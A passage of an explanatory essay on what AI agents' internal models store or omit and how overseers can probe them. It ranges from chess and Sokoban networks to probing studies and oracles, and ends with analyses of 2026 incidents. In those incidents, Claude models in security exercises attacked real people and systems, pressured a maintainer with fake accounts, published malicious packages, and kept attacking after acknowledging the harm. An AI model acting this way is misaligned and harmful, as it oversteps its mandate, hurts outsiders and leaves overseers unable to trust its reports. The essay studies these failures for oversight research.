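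Wijmans and colleagues then tried to decode the agent's earlier locations. This worked less well for detours, in which the agent went round a loop and came back. The detours didn't help it reach its goal, and its memory largely dropped them. This would be a serious loss for warehouse managers who want an estimate of floor wear, because a detour wears the concrete as much as any other trip.

When the researchers also gave agents a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence that a map could be decoded. They suspect the camera made the task easy enough to solve without a map. If so, giving an agent better sensors can reduce what it stores, because it can look again. The decoder may also have missed a map stored in another form. Each agent's memory lasted for only a single trip, and an agent that works in one building for years would have more reason to remember its layout.

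### Moves that a network considers but does not play

Some networks contain more information than their training obviously requires. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose policy network proposes a move after processing a position once, with no external search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested it on 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line. A probe used the network's internal activity to predict the move the player should make after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

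They also checked whether this information affects the choice of move. They replaced the activity on the square where the later move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Altering the most sensitive uninvolved square reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles the network solves, so the best line was also the line the network was going to play. Their probe might therefore have found only the network's own plan. An overseer who asks about alternatives needs to know whether the network also represents lines it won't play.

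A chess network seems to represent some alternatives to the line it chooses. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles in which a network was about evenly split between two first moves. Disturbing a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz could also decode moves up to seven ahead, though with low accuracy at that distance, and could not rule out that the network was matching patterns instead of planning.

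Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network sometimes computes a winning line but does not play it. In 8,648 puzzles, its middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output was a different one. Probes like those of Jenner and colleagues could still read the winning continuation. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. When the researchers pushed its internal activity away from safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

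So Leela's network may already contain part of the answer to a question like "why not sacrifice the knight?", even if it would not play the sacrifice. But all the lines in these studies were strong candidates for the best move, and none of the experiments tested whether the network represents what would follow from an ordinary bad move. Almost any chess piece can also affect who wins, so the network has little it can ignore. The results are good evidence that a planner may store alternatives it seriously considered, but they don't show either way whether it stores side effects.

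*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a network that learned from reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Of the network's 96 channels (grids of activity laid over the board), 59 hold planned paths. High activity on a square in one of these channels means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path channels.

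The network builds a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each move changes a position, so they amount to part of a model of the game. If a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. An overseer who looks at the network after it has settled may therefore find only the winning plan. To see the rejected paths, which exist only briefly, the overseer would have to watch the network while it plans.

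Routes the network never considered may still be derivable from its general rule for extending a path. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened that rule by a factor of 1.4, the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 board.

However, deriving more takes time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a network of this design given six extra thinking steps before it moved solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. The paper also notes that a probe for the directions in which boxes will move leaves out the order of the moves and the player's own route between boxes. Separate probes read these accurately, but the researchers had to think of each question and train a probe for it. Overseers would have to do the same for every aspect of a plan they care about.

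### What people notice in a maze

People also leave things out of their plans, including things in plain view. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person planning a route represents only some of the obstacles, and chooses which ones by weighing usefulness against effort. Write $c$ for the set of obstacles a person represents, $\pi_c$ for the best plan in a maze containing only those, and $U(\pi_c)$ for how well that plan does in the real maze, where every move costs 1. The value of the representation is

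$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the set. An obstacle is worth adding only if it saves more than one move. Ho and colleagues call this value-guided construal.

In their first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven visible obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The model's predictions of which obstacles were worth representing matched these ratings well. For each increase of one standard deviation in an obstacle's predicted probability of inclusion, its awareness rating was 0.133 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one point on the eight-point scale. When the researchers split the 84 obstacles at the midpoint of each measure, the two splits agreed with an effect size of $w = 0.52$, which is large by the usual convention.

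Ratings of one's own awareness are a weak measure, so another 78 people took a memory test. After finishing a maze, they saw two possible obstacles and had to say which had really been there. To separate usefulness from closeness, the mazes included obstacles that mattered for the plan but lay far from the best path. Usefulness predicted both accuracy and confidence. The logistic coefficient for accuracy was 0.65, meaning the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in usefulness.

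People might have remembered the useful obstacles simply because they were easier to see or because people had passed them. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed 88 new participants the same patterns for the same lengths of time but gave them an unrelated task. Another 80 followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path, making the same moves without having to plan. Controlling for what these groups remembered reduced the coefficient for accuracy only slightly, to 0.58. The coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039, so seeing and moving explain more of people's confidence than of their recall.

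In another version of the experiment, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones that were useful according to the model. The researchers also compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten other explanations, including distance from the path and several kinds of search. On each of the nine measures in the planning experiments, removing value-guided construal from the combined prediction worsened it the most or second most of any factor.

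The recall test resembles an overseer questioning an agent about a finished task. The participants had seen every obstacle and planned well, yet their answers about the irrelevant ones were less reliable. The tasks were short, with nothing at stake beyond the route, and people's memory limits differ from a machine's. For an agent with more memory than a person, the penalty for representing each object might be much smaller than one move. But in this model even a very small penalty excludes an object that doesn't improve the plan.

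Ho and colleagues did not explain how people find a good representation. They computed a separate plan for every possible set of obstacles, which means 128 plans for seven obstacles, and a person who did all that work would save no effort by simplifying. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. In its model, a person starts simulating a route with very little in mind, scans the area just ahead, and adds an object only when it matters to the next steps. In the paper's tests of planning and physical reasoning, this model performed as well as models that choose everything in advance, while representing fewer objects on average.

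*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies value-guided construal to driving. It uses how someone drives to estimate which objects they took into account. A driver about to overtake, for example, should represent both the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, since ignoring the second could cause a crash. Overseers could try something similar with an AI agent, to learn which of their questions it is likely to have an answer to before they rely on what it says.

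If an agent adds objects to its world model only when it needs them, what it can tell its overseers depends on when they ask. Someone who has ignored an obstacle in a maze can still look at it while the maze is on the screen. Once the maze is gone, they can't recall an obstacle that never entered memory, however long they think. Similarly, a delivery robot that has ignored the floor could measure its condition today, but it couldn't say when any damage began.

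## Experiments on what language models store and what they must work out

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of human writing, whereas a delivery robot learns from delivering parcels and MuZero from scoring points. Knowing about almost any subject people write about helps the language model predict, so its world model has to cover far more than any one task requires. The claim that a capable system may lack the answers its overseers want is therefore hardest to defend for language models.

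Floor wear dropped out of the SmartVault predictor's sum because it never affected the video, but it does affect text, since flooring contractors, insurers and warehouse managers write about it. A model that knows how fast hard wheels wear down concrete can predict their next words slightly better. Suppose a fact matters once in every billion tokens, and knowing it makes the correct token 16 times as likely. Knowing the fact then reduces the average prediction loss by only four billionths of a bit per token. But a training set of ten trillion tokens contains 10,000 such tokens, so a large network has many chances to learn it.

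The model learns general knowledge this way. No training text describes how worn aisle six of this warehouse is today, but a language model that runs the robot may know the physics that the delivery robot lacked, so it could estimate the wear from the trip records. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, therefore lets the model derive many answers that would otherwise be missing. The model may not have computed these answers already, and measuring whether it has is harder than it sounds.

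### Whether the model or the probe has the answer

A probe that reads floor wear from a network's activity might be finding an estimate the network has made, or it might be finding trip counts and load weights and calculating the wear from them. A more powerful probe is more likely to do the calculation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on this. Their probes looked at the activity of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "plural noun". For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so any success on this control task comes from the probe's own ability to memorise. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

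$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the larger one could have learned almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real tags.

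*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that each word always has the same tag in the control task, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation. An overseer has more reason to worry about a probe that works out the answer itself, and a probe that is poor at memorising random tags could still be able to multiply trips by load.

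Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods the observer can use, such as all linear probes. Each method $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability to each possible answer $y$. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the average surprise of the best method in the set:

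$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces this uncertainty, where $\varnothing$ stands for seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose an aisle has a lamp with a switch at each end, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. A model that represents both switches has complete information about the lamp, which is 1 bit. But a usual linear probe gets 0 bits, because no weighted sum of the two switches gives it a better forecast than 50%. If the model then calculates whether the lamp is on and represents the result, the same probe gets the full bit, even though the model has received no new information.

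Under the standard definition of information, processing data can never increase the information they contain about something else. Xu and colleagues point out that processing can increase usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a network's representation can likewise hold a lot of information about a variable in a form too convoluted for a given method to use.

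This gives a practical test. An answer counts as stored if a simple probe can read it, as derivable if only a more powerful method can compute it from what the model represents, and as missing if no method can. The boundary between stored and derivable is a matter of degree because it depends on how simple the probe has to be, just as it was a matter of degree for people who can quickly tell that 112 is not divisible by 3. The test also needs labelled examples, so the managers must have already measured the wear on some floors before they can train a probe for floor wear.

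### Knowledge that a task does not need

Language networks can keep information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgements. A probe still recovered tense from one network trained on this set for 82.8% of new sentences, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary sentences.

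Most of this knowledge came from earlier training. The networks started with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another system had learned for each word from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started one of their networks with random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, losing about two-thirds of its margin over guessing. The remaining margin suggests that networks also retain some irrelevant detail by accident. In an experiment with artificial data, probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was random noise with respect to the task.

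So the mathematics of abstraction, which shows what an agent can leave out, is a poor guide to what a pretrained network has left out. A robot whose controller begins as a language model starts with much knowledge that it doesn't need for deliveries, and later training need not remove it. But tense is easy to keep because it is visible in the words, so the network only has to avoid destroying it. Floor wear doesn't appear in any single observation, so a network must calculate it before it can preserve it. The networks tested were also small and differed in design from current language models.

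### Answers that a model has but does not give

Language models store some answers that they rarely or never produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues measured this in *Inside-Out* (2025) with about 1,700 questions on spouses, product manufacturers, book authors and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They scored every answer in several ways and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scored higher.

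One example question is which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The answers for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma was to produce them placed the correct answer higher in three pairs. Ranking them by how likely Gemma was to call each one true did so in five, and ranking them with a linear probe on Gemma's internal activity did so in all eight.

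Across three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The people, products and books in the test questions did not appear in the probe's training data, so it could hardly have learned the facts there. A smaller test on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, still found a gap of about 12.5%.

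This is good evidence that a model can store more than its outputs show, but weaker evidence that a readout would give overseers the answer. The probe only judges answers it is given, so to use it on a new question, an overseer needs a list of candidates that includes the right one. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick from the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the correct answer always on the list, it reached 32.0%. Asking the models whether an answer was true also recovered more of what they store than their own answers did, and an overseer can do that without a probe.

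Models also infer things about the people who talk to them. A model that has read enough of someone's writing can often guess the writer's gender, yet when asked directly it may reply that it has no access to personal information. When Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose a gender for the writer of each of 400 blog posts, it was wrong 29% of the time. On 34 responses that argued persuasively for the wrong gender, a linear probe still recovered the right one from the model's activity 74% of the time. But the probe was trained on posts by writers of known gender, so it may have learned to predict gender from the model's representation of the wording, even if the model never inferred gender itself. The sample of 34 responses is also small.

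A trained probe answers one question, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something closer to the reporter in the SmartVault example. They trained a copy of a language model to accept another copy's internal activity as part of its input, along with a question in ordinary English. Its training included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words just before or after the activity it was given. They then tested this oracle on models trained to conceal information, including some that had learned to assume that the user was of a particular gender and to deny knowing it. In tests on three kinds of secret, the oracle did better than all earlier methods based on the models' internals. When a model was giving hints about a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the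 best of those methods.

In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models six facts about each of 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. They then gave the models only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about the facts. The oracle answered about 14% of these questions correctly for the open models and about 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly. So a network's weights can hold a usable fact that doesn't show up clearly in its activity until the model is asked about it. The easiest way to get such an answer is to ask the model, provided it answers honestly. Even then the wording matters, because the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the facts.

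An oracle with billions of parameters also raises the problem that control tasks address, because it may reconstruct the text the model was reading and work out the answer itself. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage this by having another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. Together with other changes, this made the oracle's answers more specific and reduced the number of made-up details, though these were still common.

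Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to filter out mistakes. In the secret-word game, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept a result only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but an overseer using this filter would get an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

### Combining two facts without writing them down

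Suppose a model knows that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The birthplace of Russ's spouse is derivable from these facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models derive such answers internally. They invented 693 of these chains and taught four models, including GPT-4o, both facts in every chain. They also trained the models on the combined question for 450 of the chains, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions, and kept the other 243 for testing.

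The models could recall the individual facts. They also did well on new questions that combined the facts if they could write the spouse's name first, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. In the two models where Balesni and colleagues could check, the correct city was no more probable than a random one. Performance didn't improve when the researchers tried storing the fact about the marriage in earlier layers than the fact about the birthplace, so that the network would reach them in the right order, or when they tried training the network to represent the spouse partway through its computation.

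Models could combine the facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and sometimes if one of the facts was real. In 17 further sets of questions, Llama 3 8B learned facts about invented people, such as someone's favourite programming language, and then had to answer questions about real attributes, such as who created that language. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the questions correctly, compared with the roughly 64% expected if it had always combined the facts it knew.

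Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question about Russ and in another as the start of a fact about Hay, with no connection between the two. Written reasoning connects them because the name becomes part of the text the model reads next. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies of models' internal activity found that a model often retrieves the linking fact correctly but its later layers fail to use it. A probe of such a model could find Hay but not Showing.

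How often models can combine two facts also depends on what links them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined facts about 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An example with a year as the link is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

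Newer models do much better. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of a set of two-step questions about real facts without written reasoning, and 60% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The numbers carry no information about the answer, so the gain must come from the extra computation they allow. This is direct evidence that the model already had what it needed for the additional correct answers but had not yet worked them out.

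In September 2026, Subramani gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 24 questions that needed several steps, and told them to answer immediately. In one, they had to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters of the surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Other versions of the question had the same answer but described Belgrade less directly:

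| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube that has such an airport | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra presumably knows where Einstein was born, but each description added to the question puts the answer one step further away, and with enough of them Astra usually misses it. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. The test was informal, and a model may sometimes skip a step by association. Subramani suspects that Astra does better because its design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which would give it several chances to look up a fact. Raschka, however, treats reports about Astra's design as rumours.

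These results show that honest answers to short questions take much less work than they did in 2024, since a good model can now combine a few facts without writing out its reasoning. Predicting a warehouse's condition takes many more steps. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, five steps in a row would succeed 59% of the time and fifty about 0.5%. Written reasoning lets a model check its work along the way, but it gets longer as the number of steps grows.

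### Comparing facts and searching them backwards

Questions that need only one stored fact can still be hard for a language model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. The models retrieved single facts with an average accuracy of 96.6% when each biography had appeared in five wordings, with its sentences in varying order, but only 9.7% when each had appeared once. So whether a model can report a fact from its training text depends partly on how often and in how many forms the fact appeared there.

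A model that could give everyone's birth month perfectly still could not classify the month as even or odd unless it wrote the month down first. Training on 25,000 examples did not fix this, though learning to sort twelve months into two groups should take far fewer. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum, so the difficulty was not with even numbers themselves. The models failed when they had to retrieve a fact and use it in a single step. When they had to compare two people on an attribute with 100 ranked values, such as their universities, they barely beat guessing after 2.5 million examples. Training them on written reasoning as well did not improve the answers they gave without it.

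The models almost always failed to identify a person from facts about them. A model trained on text stating that Anya Forger was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton could not name the person born on that date in that town. Neither a larger model nor a different prompt helped. The models succeeded only if their training text also gave the facts in the reverse order. In principle, a model could derive the answer by checking everyone's birth date, but this would take 100,000 lookups, and the model would have to be able to list all the people.

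Overseers often need answers in the backward direction, from effect to action. An agent that learned from experience which action causes which effect may easily answer "Did you change the payroll file?", which specifies what to look up. It may do badly on "What did you change that you weren't supposed to?", because it has to search all its actions for those with a certain kind of effect. Ordinary software can easily fix this if there is a complete log, which it can search in either direction. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise suggest letting models look facts up in documents, or rewriting training text so that it also gives facts in reverse. None of these remedies covers effects that nobody recorded.

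GPT-4 and Llama 3 still made these kinds of errors in May 2024. Astra can now count the letters in a name it has only recalled, the sort of operation on a remembered fact that the older models failed at. Subramani's questions don't test backward search over obscure facts, so they don't show how much of that weakness remains.

### Accurate predictions without the right structure

A system can also predict well even if its model lacks the structure a person would expect to find. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks like those in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The networks had not learned the street map, even though they nearly always produced a valid route between a given start and destination, and a probe could usually identify from their activity which junction they had reached.

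Vafa and colleagues tested this more strictly. Two partial routes that end at the same junction and have the same destination also have the same valid continuations, but the networks often treated such routes differently. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a network's behaviour, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them in physically impossible directions. A network trained on the shortest routes failed on roughly a third of trips when the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred.

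Networks trained on random walks through the city, instead of efficient trips, were much more consistent and coped better with detours. This fits the finding that MuZero's model was least reliable for actions it seldom took. A manager who asks which streets a driver could use in an emergency is asking about roads that efficient trips may never cover. More thinking time would not help the network trained on efficient trips, because its model lacks a consistent map from which to work out the answer.

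*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same kind of test to physics. A network trained to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems did so extremely accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model that already used Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two masses a distance $r$ apart is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, but the network did badly. The formula that best described its force predictions looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

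An overseer could still get the force from this network with a little outside help. If $x_t$ is a planet's predicted position at time $t$, and $\Delta$ is a short interval, its acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{x_{t+\Delta} - 2x_t + x_{t-\Delta}}{\Delta^2}.$$

Multiplying by the planet's mass gives the force. So the network's model doesn't contain the answer, but someone who knows the physics can derive it from the network's predictions. The managers did something similar when they used the robot's routes to estimate floor wear.

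Vafa, Chang and colleagues also studied networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When these networks learned a new task, they tended to treat two boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both, even if the pieces were in different places. This is a state abstraction that keeps the differences between boards needed to predict legal moves.

Each of these networks trained on only one subject. A general language model trains on physics textbooks and on many descriptions of Manhattan, so it can state Newton's law and the fact that streets don't pass through buildings. The studies are better evidence about subjects where the training text records what happened but seldom explains why. On those subjects, a model's accurate predictions are a poor reason to trust its account of the causes.

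### Whether reinforcement learning narrows a broad model

Developers turn language models into agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. This reintroduces the pressure that led the delivery robot to ignore the floor, so one might expect the models to lose some of the broad knowledge they gained in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning appears to narrow what models do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but with many attempts per problem, the original models solved more problems in total, because the trained ones had concentrated on fewer approaches. However, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, for the same improvement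 on a new task, reinforcement learning erased less of a model's earlier ability than training on example answers did. Reinforcement learning tended to reach solutions close to the model's original behaviour.

Both studies measured what models produce, but a model can have an answer that it has stopped producing or never produced, as the Volvo example shows. A direct test would run the same probes before and after reinforcement learning, on facts that the rewarded tasks don't use. Models now get much more reinforcement learning than they did at the time of these studies, so the older results may understate its effects.

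Together, the two studies suggest that general knowledge is more likely to survive than to disappear, though neither is enough on its own. An agent built on a language model probably still stores the fact that hard wheels wear down concrete, but it isn't rewarded for applying that fact to the floor it is driving on. Even a conclusion it can reach may not affect its actions, since some models take actions that they classify as harmful when asked.

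## Side effects of AI agents in use and in realistic tests

If an agent takes an action that it would call harmful when asked, its overseers need to know what it had worked out before it acted. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents doing security exercises acted against real people and companies outside the exercise. Researchers later reran the recorded episodes many times with different information to see what changed.

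### Three explanations for the same damage

Suppose the warehouse robot drives over a cable and cuts the power to the cold store next door, spoiling a neighbour's food. The answer to "What happens if you drive over that?" may have been missing because the robot had no record of the cable or of what it supplied. The answer may have been derivable if the robot had the wiring plan and knew its own weight but never combined them, since no delivery depended on the result. Or the answer may have been stored, if the robot had predicted the power cut and drove on because spoiled food doesn't lower its score.

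The managers would fix each fault differently. Suppose the robot would rather avoid the damage. If the answer was missing, it needs better records, and if it could have worked the answer out, it needs a reason to do the calculation. If the answer was already stored, more knowledge won't help, and the managers have to forbid the route or change what they reward the robot for.

Four tests help to tell these cases apart:

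| Test | If the answer was missing | If it was derivable | If it was stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent just before it acts | It guesses or can't say | It can answer after some work | It can answer at once |
| Ask a copy that has the same evidence but isn't doing the task | The copy can't say either | The copy works it out | The copy can usually work it out |
| Tell the agent about the harm | It may stop | It may stop | It carries on |
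| Inspect its reasoning or internal activity before the act | No sign of the harm | The relevant facts, but no conclusion | The conclusion |

None of these tests is enough alone. Asking the agent a question can cause it to compute an answer it didn't already have, so a correct reply shows only that it could work out the answer. A copy of the agent can show what the evidence supports, but the original may have concluded nothing from that evidence while it was busy with the task.

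Telling the agent about the harm tests whether the harm affects its decision. If the robot drives on after the managers tell it about the cold store, the information had no value to it, and ignorance didn't cause the power cut. The robot may still have been unaware of the harm before the managers told it, since it had no reason to work it out.

### Telling the model that its target is a real person

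In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network in a security exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

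Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full analysis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They let Mythos 5 continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the results of its actions. They also asked it direct questions about the same situation.

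With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. If it had a 12% chance of stopping in each run, 25 runs without a stop would occur only about 4% of the time. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in situations where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour when asked whether the maintainer was real, so the size of the gap depends on the wording of the question.

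In these reruns, the answer can't have been missing, because the text given to the model contained the fact and the model drew the right conclusion from that text when asked. Also, an agent that causes harm only because it lacks a fact should stop, at least some of the time, once it has the fact.

It is harder to tell whether the model worked out the harm as it attacked. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have inferred the harm, or may have done so without writing it down. But when Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Giving the model 16 facts about the victim did not have this effect, which suggests that the harm itself had little influence on the model's choice.

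The evidence about the original incident is weaker, because when few statements were added, Mythos 5 mostly didn't call the attack harmful and out of scope, even when asked. The researchers had also removed words such as "persona" and "sim" from the summary, which had described real people as if they were simulated. In the original incident, then, the agent was working from notes that wrongly described the maintainer as simulated, and an honest readout of those notes would have repeated the mistake. The three explanations leave out the possibility that the notes were wrong.

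### How a wrong answer can persist

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines how a model can settle on such an answer. It covers four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic had concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and it regretted relying on what they said they believed.

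In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. To test what the model could have known, researchers showed separate copies of it each piece of output it had received, one at a time, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly took the output as a sign of a real system for about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for 27%.

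Part of this gap has innocent causes. Only the copies were asked a direct question, which may explain the 27%. The working model's instructions also ruled out internet access, so it had some reason to doubt what it saw, but evidence that the internet was real should soon have outweighed that doubt. Suppose the model, given its instructions, started with odds of 1 to 99 that the internet was real, and each independent clue was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven clues, the odds would be 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet, and after 14 they would be about 165 to 1. The run lasted more than 1,800 actions. The clues weren't fully independent, since a perfect copy of the internet would explain all of them, but the model never systematically tested that possibility.

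Its answers also got worse as the evidence accumulated. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this about 88% of the time. The rate fell to around 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 40% after a later summary replaced the detailed record. Overseers who waited for the model to gather more information before questioning it would have received less accurate answers.

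When the researchers made the evidence of a real internet more obvious at the point of decision, the rate at which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. One line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

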